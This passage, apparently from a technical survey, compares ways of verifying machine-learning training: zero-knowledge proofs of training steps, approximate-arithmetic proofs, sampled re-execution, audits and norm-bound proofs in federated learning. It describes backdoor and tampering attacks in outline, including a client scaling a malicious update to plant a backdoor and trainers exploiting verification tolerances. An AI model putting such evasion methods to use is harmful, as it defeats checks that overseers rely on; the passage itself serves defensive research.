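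Another way to save work is to postpone checking the commitment openings, which usually takes the verifier longer than the sumcheck rounds do. With an aggregatable commitment, the prover merges each training step's opening with the earlier ones, and the verifier checks a single merged opening at the end.

Recursive systems use hash functions such as Poseidon because of the gap between 700 million constraints and 3 million, but cryptographers have studied these functions for far less time than SHA-256. A weakness in the hash would do more damage in a recursive proof than in PA-FL Lite. In PA-FL Lite, an attacker who could find collisions in Poseidon could swap rows after committing to them. In a recursive proof, a weak hash might also let the trainer steer the random numbers that the checks depend on. The trainer would need to forge only one step to fake the run, because they could insert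 any weights at that point and prove the remaining steps honestly.

Even a perfect hash would leave two theoretical gaps. The usual security proofs treat the hash as an ideal random function, which has no code. Recursion has to write the real hash's code into the circuit, so those proofs no longer strictly apply. The argument for knowledge soundness also weakens as the chain grows, because it works backwards one proof at a time and each link multiplies the work. Cryptographers generally accept both gaps, since nobody knows of an attack on a well-designed system that exploits the length of the chain.

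Combining the proofs in a tree shortens the chain. The trainer proves each step separately, then proves that pairs of neighbouring proofs are valid and fit together, then does the same for pairs of pairs, and so on. For 3,125 steps, the tree has 12 levels. The trainer can also prove the steps in parallel if it stores the weights after each one, which takes about 125 GB per epoch for a model with 10 million weights.

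### Kaizen

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combines these ideas in a system called Kaizen. It proves each step of mini-batch gradient descent with sumcheck, working backwards through the layers, then joins the steps by recursion with aggregatable commitments. After each step, the trainer has a commitment to the current weights and a proof for all the steps so far. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, so a verifier who cares about that number should ask for it in the public statement. Otherwise the trainer could stop at whichever step gives the model that looks best.

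Kaizen's main test is VGG-11 with 10 million parameters and a batch size of 16. Proving takes 15 minutes per training step. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. At the rates in the section on constraints, the flat Groth16 circuit for the same step would take between 44 hours and 4.3 days to prove, so Kaizen is at least 170 times faster, although the hardware differs.

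An earlier version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reported that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step and produced a 1.36 MB proof that took 103 milliseconds to check. It estimated that Kaizen was 43 times faster than generic recursion, which turns the whole training step and the verifier into one standard circuit. The current version estimates 24 times. Multiplying these ratios by Kaizen's proving times shows that the estimate for generic recursion fell from nearly 16 hours per step to 6. The revision notes mention new calculations of the circuit's size, which probably explain most of the drop. Kaizen's memory advantage shrank even more, from 224 times to 27. Both comparisons depend on an estimate of what generic recursion would need, so the current version's proving time for Kaizen, 15 minutes per step, is the more useful figure.

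Independent confirmation is missing. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen has no public implementation, so its comparison uses the published figures.

An inference prover can reuse one commitment to fixed weights, but Kaizen needs a new commitment at every training step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that, with one hash-based scheme, committing to 2²⁸ numbers and proving an opening takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

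### SUMMER

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, are harder to prove in one respect. The network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. At each position it computes the new state from the old one and the next item:

new state = tanh(W · old state + U · item)

The weights W and U are the same at every position. The backward pass runs through the positions in reverse, and the gradient of W is a sum over all of them. The proof must therefore show that every position used the same weights, that each state was passed correctly to the next position, and that each error signal was passed correctly to the previous one.

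*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) presents the first system to prove complete training steps for such a network, including the update. The system proves the matrix products with sumcheck and uses the LogUp lookup argument for softmax and tanh (a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1). The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the backward pass only has to square the output that the forward pass has already proved. The system then combines the commitments and proofs of the separate steps with Merkle trees.

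Proving takes 70.1 seconds per step for a character-level model with 12 million parameters. This is 8.5 times faster than generic recursion and uses 11.6 times less memory. The proof is 165 kB and takes 20 milliseconds to check.

| | Kaizen | SUMMER |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11, convolutional | character-level, recurrent |
| Parameters | 10 million | 12 million |
| Proving time per step | 15 minutes | 70.1 seconds |
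| Proof size | 1.63 MB | 165 kB |
| Time to check | 130 ms | 20 ms |
| Proving 3,125 steps in sequence | 33 days | 2.5 days |

SUMMER is nearly 13 times faster per step, but the two steps involve different amounts of work. A VGG-11 step with a batch of 16 needs about 7.3 billion multiplications. A step of SUMMER's recurrent network, which has 12 million weights, needs about 0.9 billion if it reads a single sequence of 25 characters. In that case, most of SUMMER's advantage would come from the smaller step.

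### A month of proving for one epoch

At Kaizen's rate of 15 minutes per step, the 3,125 steps of one CIFAR-10 epoch take 46,875 minutes to prove, or about 33 days. At the earlier rate of 22 minutes per step, they would take about 48 days. A modern GPU trains the same epoch in under a minute, so proving takes more than 45,000 times as long. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, and proving a hundred epochs would take nearly nine years.

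Proving steps in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total computation. A hundred machines would take about eight hours to prove the steps of one epoch, plus the time to merge the proofs in a tree.

Federated learning helps a little because it splits the data among clients. Suppose ten clients equally share CIFAR-10, which researchers now treat as a toy dataset, and each trains for one epoch per round. Each client then runs 313 steps per round and needs more than three days to prove them. Over 25 rounds, each client would spend 81 days on proving.

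The verifier takes 130 milliseconds to check a proof, whether it covers one epoch or a hundred, and the proof is about 4% of the size of the model at four bytes per weight. Checking took 27 days in the scheme that split iris training into 90,000 separate proofs. Recursion has solved the problem of slow verification, so further progress has to come from faster proving. On a GPU, *zkDL* takes under a second on average to prove each training step of a simpler network, but it doesn't combine the proofs into one.

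### The proof covers a different computation

GPUs train in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost the same way, leaving 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that the same program can therefore give different results when run twice on identical hardware.

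Kaizen, SUMMER and the other systems so far prove training runs done in fixed-point arithmetic, which doesn't help a firm that has already trained a model on GPUs in floating point. The model's weights differ from those a fixed-point run would produce, and the differences tend to grow with every step, so the firm has no valid witness.

Circuits can reproduce floating-point rounding exactly, but they need a great many constraints. *Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) counts about 22.6 billion constraints for running GPT-2 on 32 tokens in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and estimates that proving it would take 45 hours on a single thread. Sumcheck's shortcut for matrix products isn't available, because it needs exact sums, whereas floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition.

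A trainer can also make the GPU computations repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, mostly in the backward pass of the attention layers. Larger models often split each matrix across several GPUs. Settings that make communication between those GPUs repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and a faster method exists only as a design. Repeatability lets a checker rerun a step and compare the results bit by bit, but a proof of that step still has to reproduce the GPU's rounding.

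### Proofs that tolerate rounding

Bitan and colleagues take the opposite approach and let the proof itself be approximate. In the earlier sumcheck example, the prover sent g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X², and the verifier checked that g(0) + g(1) was exactly 100. In the approximate protocol, the verifier accepts if the sum is within a tolerance δ of 100, so the prover and verifier can both compute in floating point.

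A cheating prover can now be nearly right. In the same example, the polynomial for the false total of 106 differs from the true one by 6 − 6X. In a finite field, a check at any random point except X = 1 reveals the error. With real numbers, a random point of 0.9 shrinks the error from 6 to 0.6. Over many rounds, a lucky prover could reduce a large error until it falls within the tolerance.

Bitan and colleagues bound the chance of this. With v rounds, polynomials of degree d and n possible random points, a false claim that is off by Δ gets through with a probability of at most about

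v · d / n + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where c is about 2d if the protocol uses complex numbers. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes ten rounds of degree 2, so c is 4. To catch a false claim half the time, the second term requires an error about 190 trillion times the tolerance. The usual 64-bit floating-point numbers carry 53 bits of precision, which would leave errors of up to about 2% of the largest values undetected. For one chance in a trillion, the ratio rises to about 2²⁰³, and the arithmetic would need over 200 bits. Bitan and colleagues describe the bound as loose, and their numerical analysis gives better values. GPUs, however, train mostly in 16-bit and 32-bit formats, so the gap is wide.

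Recursion makes the problem worse because the circuit needs a proof with no live verifier, so the prover has to derive the random points by hashing. A cheating prover can then retry each round until it gets a favorable point, and Bitan and colleagues show that this lets it make steady progress from round to round. They leave both an implementation and commitments that stay secure under approximation to later work.

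Das, Gupta and colleagues extend the idea from a single sum to circuits with many layers in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). They set the tolerances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer. They also give a zero-knowledge version. The prover's work is close to proportional to the size of the circuit, but the precision their theorem requires grows with its depth. For 50 layers and 10 billion operations, the formula gives roughly 19,000 bits before constant factors. This is an upper limit, and the true requirement may be far lower. The results are theoretical, and the paper reports no timings.

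Spain is the only system in this line of work with a working implementation. Its proof protocol uses exact arithmetic but lets each constraint hold approximately, within a set margin, so it can easily express comparisons. To show that x is at least y, the prover supplies a number t with t² ≈ x − y, which exists only if x − y is nonnegative to within the margin. This test fails in an ordinary finite field because "negative" numbers there can have square roots. ReLU takes three constraints instead of one per bit, and division takes one. After the prover commits to its values, the verifier picks a random large prime, and the prover shows modulo that prime that the squared errors of all the constraints have a small sum.

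For GPT-2 on 32 tokens, Spain needs 41.9 million constraints, 540 times fewer than the exact floating-point version. Proving takes 750 seconds on one thread, about 11,000 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 78 seconds, which is also longer than running the model. zkGPT, which is specialised to this model and uses fixed-point arithmetic, proves the same run in 64 seconds. Spain is also interactive and doesn't hide the witness, so it can't yet protect a private dataset or be used inside a recursive proof. DeStefano and colleagues tested Spain on inference, linear programs and simulations, but not on training.

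No proof system that uses approximate constraints is practical for training yet. Spain shows that these constraints can remove most of the work of reproducing rounding, but a training system would also need zero knowledge, proofs that don't require a live verifier, and a much faster prover.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

Proving a training run for the largest AI models has an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute this figure to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI.

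The bar is so high because Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and they want checks that hold up against a state determined to hide violations. The estimate also assumes proofs of the existing kind, in which the trainer converts the model to fixed point and proves every operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the estimate as accurate for such methods, and add that they also expose the model's architecture because it appears in the public statement.

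The figure is in line with measured overheads. DeStefano and colleagues put the usual overhead of succinct proofs at 100,000 to a million times, and Kaizen's is above 45,000 times. VeriLoRA's fine-tuning steps and Solberg's inference proofs have far lower overheads, but nobody has shown similarly low overheads for full training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a budget of $100 million for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If computing for the proof were priced the same as computing for training, an overhead of 500,000 times would cost $50 trillion. An overhead of 50 times, roughly that of Solberg's inference proofs, would still cost $5 billion. The scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, which nobody has built, aims to add 2% to 10% to the training budget. The trainer would prove only the steps that an auditor picks, which keeps the figure low, but the figure excludes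 the cost of those proofs.

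## Proving less than the full run

A verifier who can't wait a month for a full proof can ask for a narrower one. The proof can cover only a property of the finished model, so that the proving work no longer depends on how long the training took, or it can cover a random sample of the training steps. Both options give a dishonest trainer more opportunity to cheat than a full proof does.

### A model close to the best one

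A proof of every training step doesn't rule out the seed-picking described earlier, in which a trainer tries many runs and proves only the one they like. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which predict yes or no from a weighted sum of the inputs, with 1,000 different seeds on each of five datasets. They set aside close calls, where a reference model's probability was between 0.45 and 0.55. Depending on the dataset, 1.5% to 13.5% of the remaining predictions flipped under at least one seed. If these predictions decided loans, a lender could reject one of the affected applicants by choosing the right seed, and the proof of training would still verify.

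A single verifier can solve this by choosing the seed. With many verifiers, each would want their own seed, and the trainer would have to retrain for each one. Hashing the data commitment to get the seed doesn't help, because the trainer can keep changing the commitment's random padding until they get a seed that suits them. A public source of randomness works if it publishes its value after the trainer commits, but everyone then depends on that source.

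Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the training out of the statement. The prover shows that the committed weights lie within a distance ε of the best possible weights for the committed data. Neither side needs to know the best weights. If the loss is bowl-shaped (convex) and its curvature is at least m everywhere, then

distance to the best weights ≤ size of the gradient / m

For example, in the one-weight model from the first section, with input 4 and target 14, the loss is (4w − 14)², whose curvature is 32 everywhere. At w = 3 the gradient is −16, so the best weight is at most 16/32 = 0.5 away, and it is in fact 3.5.

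The smallest curvature is unknown for most models, but trainers often add a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small, which guarantees a curvature of at least λ. The prover can therefore divide by λ, although a small λ gives a looser bound. Rounding could also make the gradient look smaller than it is, so the circuit carries a lower and an upper bound for every number and rounds them outwards. Rounding errors can then only make the proved distance larger than the true one.

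The proof needs one pass over the data, however many epochs the training took. Proving took 13 minutes for 30,162 records with 44 features and 4.9 hours for 246,013 records with 121 features. The prover and verifier exchanged between 4 and 203 GB. The proved distance was below 0.01 for all five datasets.

Tan and colleagues report a circuit of logic gates up to 246 times smaller than one that proves 1,000 epochs step by step. Measured in multiplications, as in R1CS, the circuit is only 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller. They also estimate that their proofs are about 30 times faster than those of the 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because the two use different proof systems.

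This statement also avoids the floating-point problem. It doesn't depend on how the trainer found the weights, so training can run on GPUs as usual. Picking seeds gains the trainer very little, because every acceptable model makes nearly the same predictions. At ε = 0.01, none of 1,000 random models within that distance reversed a confident prediction, although they reversed 10% to 16% of the borderline ones. The trainer can still invent the data or leave out inconvenient records.

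The method works for models with a convex loss, such as linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. Researchers have rewritten some neural networks as convex problems, but Tan and colleagues tested only logistic regression and support vector machines, and they say their techniques don't apply to the networks Kaizen targets. The loss of an ordinary network has many points where the gradient is zero, and some of those points correspond to bad models, so a small gradient proves little.

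### Checking boosted trees from the leaves up

Decision trees allow a check that takes less work than the training and is just as strict. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves the training of XGBoost, a widely used library for tables of data such as credit records. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At every node, it picks the question (for example, "is the income below 30,000?") that best separates the records. Each leaf holds a number used in the prediction.

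Repeating this inside a proof would mean sorting hidden records into hidden groups at every node, which takes a lot of work. The prover starts from the finished trees instead:

1. They run every record through every tree, note the leaf it reaches and keep a running prediction for it.
2. They total up the prediction errors of the records in each leaf, then add these totals together from the leaves to the root.
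3. They show that the question at each node scores at least as well as every alternative, and that each leaf's number follows from its totals.

Each tree depends on the earlier ones only through the running predictions from the first step, so the prover can handle the trees in parallel.

Melissaris and colleagues show that this check passes if and only if the model is exactly what the training algorithm would have produced, so it guarantees as much as a full proof of training. Their version of XGBoost makes no random choices, so the trainer has no seed to choose. The trainer could still invent the data, or try many values for public settings such as tree depth and declare the most convenient ones.

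A proof for 100 trees of depth 5 takes 19 to 53 minutes on one thread over a fast local network. The number of records has little effect on the time. A dataset of 569 breast-cancer records took 19 minutes, and one of about 30,000 credit-card customers took 22. On a slower network the proof takes 32 to 93 minutes, because the two parties exchange 52 to 154 GB. The verifier has to take part in the protocol, so no one else can verify the proof later.

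Comparisons need the most care, because a prover who can reverse one could present a poor question as the best. Circuits usually find the sign of a number by splitting it into bits, but modulo many primes, a cheating prover can find a second set of bits that gives the opposite sign. Melissaris and colleagues use a prime of the form 2ⁿ − 1, where only zero has two sets of bits, and add one check to cover that case. With three bits, for example, the prime is 7, and both 000 and 111 equal 0 modulo 7.

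This method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because a network's final weights don't record the steps that led to them, whereas a finished decision tree contains every decision made in training. Anyone with the data can judge each of the tree's decisions.

### A loss on data the auditor picks afterwards

An auditor often cares less about the training procedure than about a particular property of the model or its data. In ZkAudit, the protocol from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the trainer first proves every training step on a committed dataset, in an order set by public randomness. The auditor can then choose any function of the data and the weights, and the trainer publishes the result with a proof that they computed it correctly.

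The audits themselves are cheap. One estimates an item's true rank in a film recommendation model to check whether the provider is suppressing it. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. A copyright audit, in which the trainer proves that no image in the dataset resembles the rights holder's work, cost $108 for 1,020 training images.

The training proofs cost more. For MobileNetV2, one training step on a single image takes 48 to 328 seconds to prove, depending on the precision. Proving a full training run cost an estimated $282 at the cheapest setting that kept accuracy within 1% of normal. The copyright audit depends on this proof, because without it the trainer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another one. ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data in the committed set, and it reveals the model's architecture.

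*zkLLMPoT* describes a protocol that drops the training proof and keeps a version of the audit:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average next-word loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer proves the value that the committed weights reach on those texts.

The trainer has to commit first, because otherwise they could train on the test texts. The auditor also needs new texts for each model, since the trainer has seen the old ones. The measure can be a plain loss, the difference in loss between two groups, to test fairness, or the loss on one particular document, where an unusually low value suggests that the model memorised it.

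For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for a 512-token text. For 13 billion parameters it takes 131 seconds. These times are sums of component timings, some of them interpolated from other sizes, and the inputs were made-up numbers of the right dimensions. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate, about half an hour for 13 billion parameters, but the trainer does this only once per model. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and the auditor can check them in under half a second.

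Although the system's name refers to a proof of training, it proves nothing about the training or its data. A trainer who copied someone else's model or trained on stolen medical records would pass as easily as an honest one. The system also relies on the BLS12-381 curve, one of those in the December 2026 warnings, to enforce the order of the steps. Anyone who could break the curve could commit first and choose the weights after seeing the texts.

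A good average can also hide targeted tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) manipulated the training of an image classifier and a language model to change ten chosen predictions in each. Every attack succeeded, but accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who measures the loss on ordinary text would almost certainly miss such tampering.

A single 512-token text is also a small sample. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2, the average loss over the text has a standard error of about 0.09. That is small enough to detect the drop of about 0.3 that specialised training on biomedical text has produced, but too large to tell two similar models apart.

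### Re-running a sample of the steps

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, needs no zero-knowledge proof. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the batches. A verifier re-runs some of the intervals and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. Repeating an honest run on GPUs gives slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate some distance. Later researchers found that cheaters can exploit this tolerance to pass the check without following the declared training.

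The tolerance grows with the length of the interval. Su and colleagues attacked a distance check of this kind on a language model, steering the training towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as the check allowed. All of the attacks succeeded when the verifier compared the weights only every 2,000 steps, and none succeeded when it compared them after every step.

OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, uses a stricter comparison. It is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the order of the batches and every setting. The provider trains the model, saves the weights every 2,000 steps and commits to them. After the provider commits, public randomness decides which intervals a committee of five will re-run.

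At the end of an interval, each committee member has two sets of weights, their own and the provider's. They compute the gradient for both on the same batch and compare the gradients, because weight updates tend to shrink a deviation. They compare the whole spread of differences, since a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few weights. Su and colleagues set the limits on these differences by running honest training on ten types of GPU and tripling the largest differences they saw.

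They then tried to cheat by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing in lower precision and altering the data, and the check caught every case. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them could raise the score of a chosen wrong answer by only a few millionths, compared with 0.6 without the check. In tests with the limits tripled, honest providers failed the check at most 1.1% of the time.

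When each of the five committee members re-runs 5% of the training steps, OVIG adds 14.3% to the amount of computing, for a run of a million steps that trains 25 million of the weights in a 4-billion-parameter model. Together the members repeat the equivalent of a quarter of the training, so the estimate seems to be based on re-running a step taking about half as much computing as the original. The saved weights take up 46 GiB, compared with 91 TiB if the provider saved them after every step.

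Sampling usually catches a provider who cuts corners throughout the run, but it usually misses one who tampers with a single interval. A million steps make 500 intervals, and the committee re-runs 25 of them, or 5%. That sample includes at least one bad interval about 93% of the time if 10% of the intervals are bad, but only 5% of the time if just one is. In the experiment with the ten chosen predictions, 100 tampered steps per prediction were enough, and a single interval has 2,000 steps.

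Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, which the provider loses if the committee catches it cheating. In their example, a deposit of about $500 is enough to make skipping work unprofitable. By their formula, deterring a provider that would gain $1 million from a hidden backdoor would take a deposit of about $21 million.

The committee also needs the training data, and most of its members have to be honest. OVIG therefore suits a customer who rents GPUs and doesn't mind publishing the dataset, but not one with confidential records.

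### Proving a sample of the steps

A zero-knowledge proof of the sampled steps would let the auditor check them without seeing the data. The scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for the largest training runs, which nobody has built yet, would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the architecture, which stays private.
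2. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step and link the hashes into a chain. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the trainer didn't produce.
3. Once the hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its tables.
4. The trainer re-runs that step from saved weights and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs.

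The proof covers the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding. This takes about 90 constraints per multiply-add, far too many for a whole matrix product, so the trainer proves only 4,605 random entries of most products. The chance of missing every error is about 10⁻²⁰ if 1% of the entries are wrong, but the check finds an error only 37% of the time if one entry in 10,000 is wrong.

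The proofs could also include a running total of arithmetic operations. A regulator could then check that a run stayed below a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated overhead is 2% to 10%. Most of it comes from making the GPU computations repeatable, and hashing accounts for 0.5% to 1.5% of the training cost. Saving the weights of the last 100 steps takes 81 TB. For older steps, the trainer would have to store far more data or recompute the weights from an earlier checkpoint.

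The proofs come on top of that. Proving one sampled step takes about 26 trillion constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, so 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours. That is roughly 7,400 GPU-hours, or 0.07% of the whole run's 10 million. A 95% chance of catching a trainer who tampers with 1% of the steps requires sampling about 300 steps. Proving all of them in full would add about 22% to the run's computing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total overhead of verification at a fraction of a percent, so most challenges must cover only a small part of a step.

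They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special-purpose verification chips. The estimate depends on progress on thirteen open problems, three of which they consider critical:

- **Repeatable attention.** The backward pass of the attention layers runs 23% to 82% slower when its results have to be repeatable. The target is under 5%.
- **Matching network traffic to the computation.** The software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format, so the auditor can't yet tell which bytes on the cable belong to which table.
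- **Proving the backward pass.** Nobody has proved it in native floating point for a language model with even a million weights. Kaizen managed ten million weights, but in fixed point and for an image classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest problem, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

In a run of this size, they expect roughly 100 to 1,000 hardware errors that no one notices at the time. An honest trainer could not prove a step containing such an error, and if the auditor excuses occasional failures, a cheater can pass off tampering as a fault. The network devices also can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The first version would leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning, although both are now important in training the largest models.

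### Choosing between them

| Method | What it establishes | Who sees the training data | Cost | What a cheater can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimum proof | The weights are close to the best ones for the committed data (convex losses only) | Trainer only | 13 minutes to 4.9 hours | Invent or select the data |
| Boosted-tree check (ZKBoost) | The trees are exactly what training on the committed data produces | Trainer only | 19 to 53 minutes, 52 to 154 GB exchanged | Invent or select the data |
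| Loss on later-chosen texts (zkLLMPoT) | The committed weights reach a stated loss | Trainer only | 41 to 59 seconds for 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion (component timings) | Train on anything, copy a model or plant a backdoor |
| Re-running sampled steps (OVIG) | The sampled intervals match the declared training within a tolerance | The whole committee | 14.3% extra computing with 5% sampled | Tamper with one interval and escape 95% of the time |
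| Proving sampled steps (not built) | The sampled steps match commitments made during training | Trainer only, though the auditor's network devices handle raw traffic | An estimated 2% to 10% extra, plus the proofs | Tamper with a few steps or a few entries |

Few of these methods suit a client in a federation. Re-running a client's steps would expose the data that federated learning is meant to protect. A near-optimum proof doesn't work even for a simple model, because a client usually takes only a few steps from the shared weights in each round and doesn't reach the best weights for its own data. Proving sampled steps needs network devices and machinery designed for large data centres. A loss check is the easiest to adapt, and some federated schemes already have clients prove the accuracy of their local models. However, a client could pass that check with an update trained on data it never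 declared.

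## Checking updates and aggregation in federated learning

Participants in a federated round can prove several things, and a proof of training takes by far the most computing. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 schemes, seven using zero-knowledge proofs and six using trusted hardware, and sorted what the schemes prove into seven claims. Clients can prove four of these claims and the aggregator the other three.

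### Seven claims and how their costs grow

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks in a test setup that split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, about 500 each, with 40 clients taking part in each round. The model was ResNet-20, with 0.27 million weights. The example here assumes that each client makes one pass over its images per round.

| Claim | What the proof shows | Cost grows with | In the example | Schemes (of 13) |
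|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The client's data match a dataset it committed to earlier | data | 500 | 2 |
| Correct training | The update results from running the declared algorithm on those data | epochs × data × model size | 135 million | 6 |
| Admissible update | The update obeys a stated limit, such as a maximum size | model size | 270,000 | 5 |
| Freshness | The proof belongs to this round and this starting model | constant | 1 | 1 |
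| Correct admission | The aggregator accepted exactly the clients whose proofs passed | clients | 40 | 2 |
| Correct aggregation | The new model combines the accepted updates by the declared rule | clients × model size | 10.8 million | 10 |
| Same result for everyone | The aggregator sent all clients the same model | constant | 1 | 3 |

Binding a client to its data takes about one hash per example, and the client can reuse the commitment in later rounds. Training, by contrast, runs every example through the whole model in every epoch. Checking a limit on the update involves only the final 270,000 numbers, however long the client trained, and the aggregator reads one such list per client. Including the round number in the statement is enough to show that an update is fresh, and publishing a hash of the new model is enough to show that clients share the same result.

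These orders leave out constant factors, which are large for training. ResNet-20 uses 41 million multiply-adds per image, or about three times that with the backward pass, so one pass over 500 images needs about 62 billion products. Checking a limit on the size of the update needs only 270,000 squares. At the Groth16 speeds measured earlier, a client would spend 12 to 28 days proving its training for a single round. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, measured on a larger network, proving 32 steps would take about eight hours. Proving that the update is admissible takes 75.6 seconds with ACORN, described below.

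This difference largely explains why few schemes use zero-knowledge proofs to prove training. Six of the 13 schemes address correct training, but four of those rely on trusted hardware. Of the seven that use zero-knowledge proofs, three have clients prove that their submission stays within bounds or that their model is accurate, and two have them prove the training itself. One of these two is the scheme by Xing and colleagues that took 90,000 proofs for the iris flowers. The other, Federify, trains a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which needs only averages and variances and has no backward pass.

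The claims are also largely independent. If a proof of correct training doesn't bind the client to a fixed dataset, the client can invent a new one every round. Correct training guarantees an admissible update only if the declared algorithm enforces the limit, for example by shrinking any update that exceeds it.

### Why hidden updates need a proof of their size

An aggregator that can read the updates doesn't need a proof that they are small, because it can measure them itself. But attackers can reconstruct training data from model updates, so many federations use secure aggregation. Each client masks its update so that the aggregator can recover only the sum, but the masking also hides malicious updates.

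A single malicious update can put a backdoor in the shared model. Lycklama and colleagues trained one client's model to label green cars as birds, multiplied its update by 100, and submitted it in one round. The shared model then also labeled green cars as birds, because the enlarged update outweighed those of the 39 honest clients.

The usual defence is a bound on the L2 norm of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a bound of 5, no client in a plain average of 40 clients' updates can move the shared model by more than 5/40 = 0.125 per round. Lycklama and colleagues found that this bound stopped the one-round attack, including three versions designed to work within the bound. It also prevented the backdoor when the attacker took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

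### Proving a norm bound on a masked update

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, adds such a bound to secure aggregation. Clients commit to every entry of their update and attach range proofs. These commitments add a lot of communication, as *ByzSFL* notes. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2022), in *ACORN*, cut the client's communication by more than 30 times compared with earlier work, at a similar computing cost. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, add a way to finish the round when some clients cheat. Their protocol works as follows:

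1. The client picks 256 secret random numbers as a one-time key. A public matrix stretches the key into one mask value per weight. The client scales up each entry of its update, adds the mask value and a little random noise, and sends the result.
2. It splits the key into 512 shares, one for each member of a committee of clients, and encrypts each share for its recipient.
3. It commits to the update, the key, the shares and the main part of the noise, and sends a proof about them.
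4. The aggregator checks the proofs, drops the clients that fail, and forwards the remaining shares to the committee.
5. Each committee member compares its shares with the commitments. If a share is wrong, the member sends the aggregator evidence that anyone can check, and the aggregator drops the client that sent it.
6. The members add up their shares from the remaining clients and send only the totals. From these the aggregator rebuilds the sum of the keys, even if a few members lie, and removes the masks from the sum of the updates.

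For example, suppose two clients have updates of 5 and −2, with a scale factor of 100. The first has a mask of 3,017 and noise of 2, so it sends 3,519. The second has a mask of 1,204 and noise of −1, so it sends 1,003. The aggregator adds these to get 4,522. It learns only the sum of the masks, 4,221, and subtracts that from the total to get 301, which rounds to 300 and gives the correct sum of 3.

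The proof in step 3 has to cover the noise as well as the update. If the first client used noise of 5,000, the noise would shift the decoded sum by 50, even though the client's committed update was only 5. The proof also shows that the client masked the same update it committed to, and that the shares belong to the key it used.

#### From an inequality to an equation

To prove that an update's squared norm is at most B², the client finds four whole numbers whose squares add up to B² minus the squared norm. Such numbers exist whenever the bound holds because, by Lagrange's theorem, every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. This turns the norm bound from an inequality into an equation.

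For the update (3, −4, 2) and a norm bound of B = 6, the squared coordinates add up to 29, which is 7 less than B² = 36. Since 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1², the client commits to 2, 1, 1 and 1 and proves that all seven squares add up to 36. The update (5, 4, 0) has a squared norm of 41, so the difference would be −5, which is not a sum of squares.

In a finite field, however, −5 can be a sum of squares. Modulo 101, it equals 96, which is 8² + 4² + 4² + 0². The total is then 41 + 96 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 36, so the check would pass. The client must therefore also prove that its numbers are too small for the total to reach the prime.

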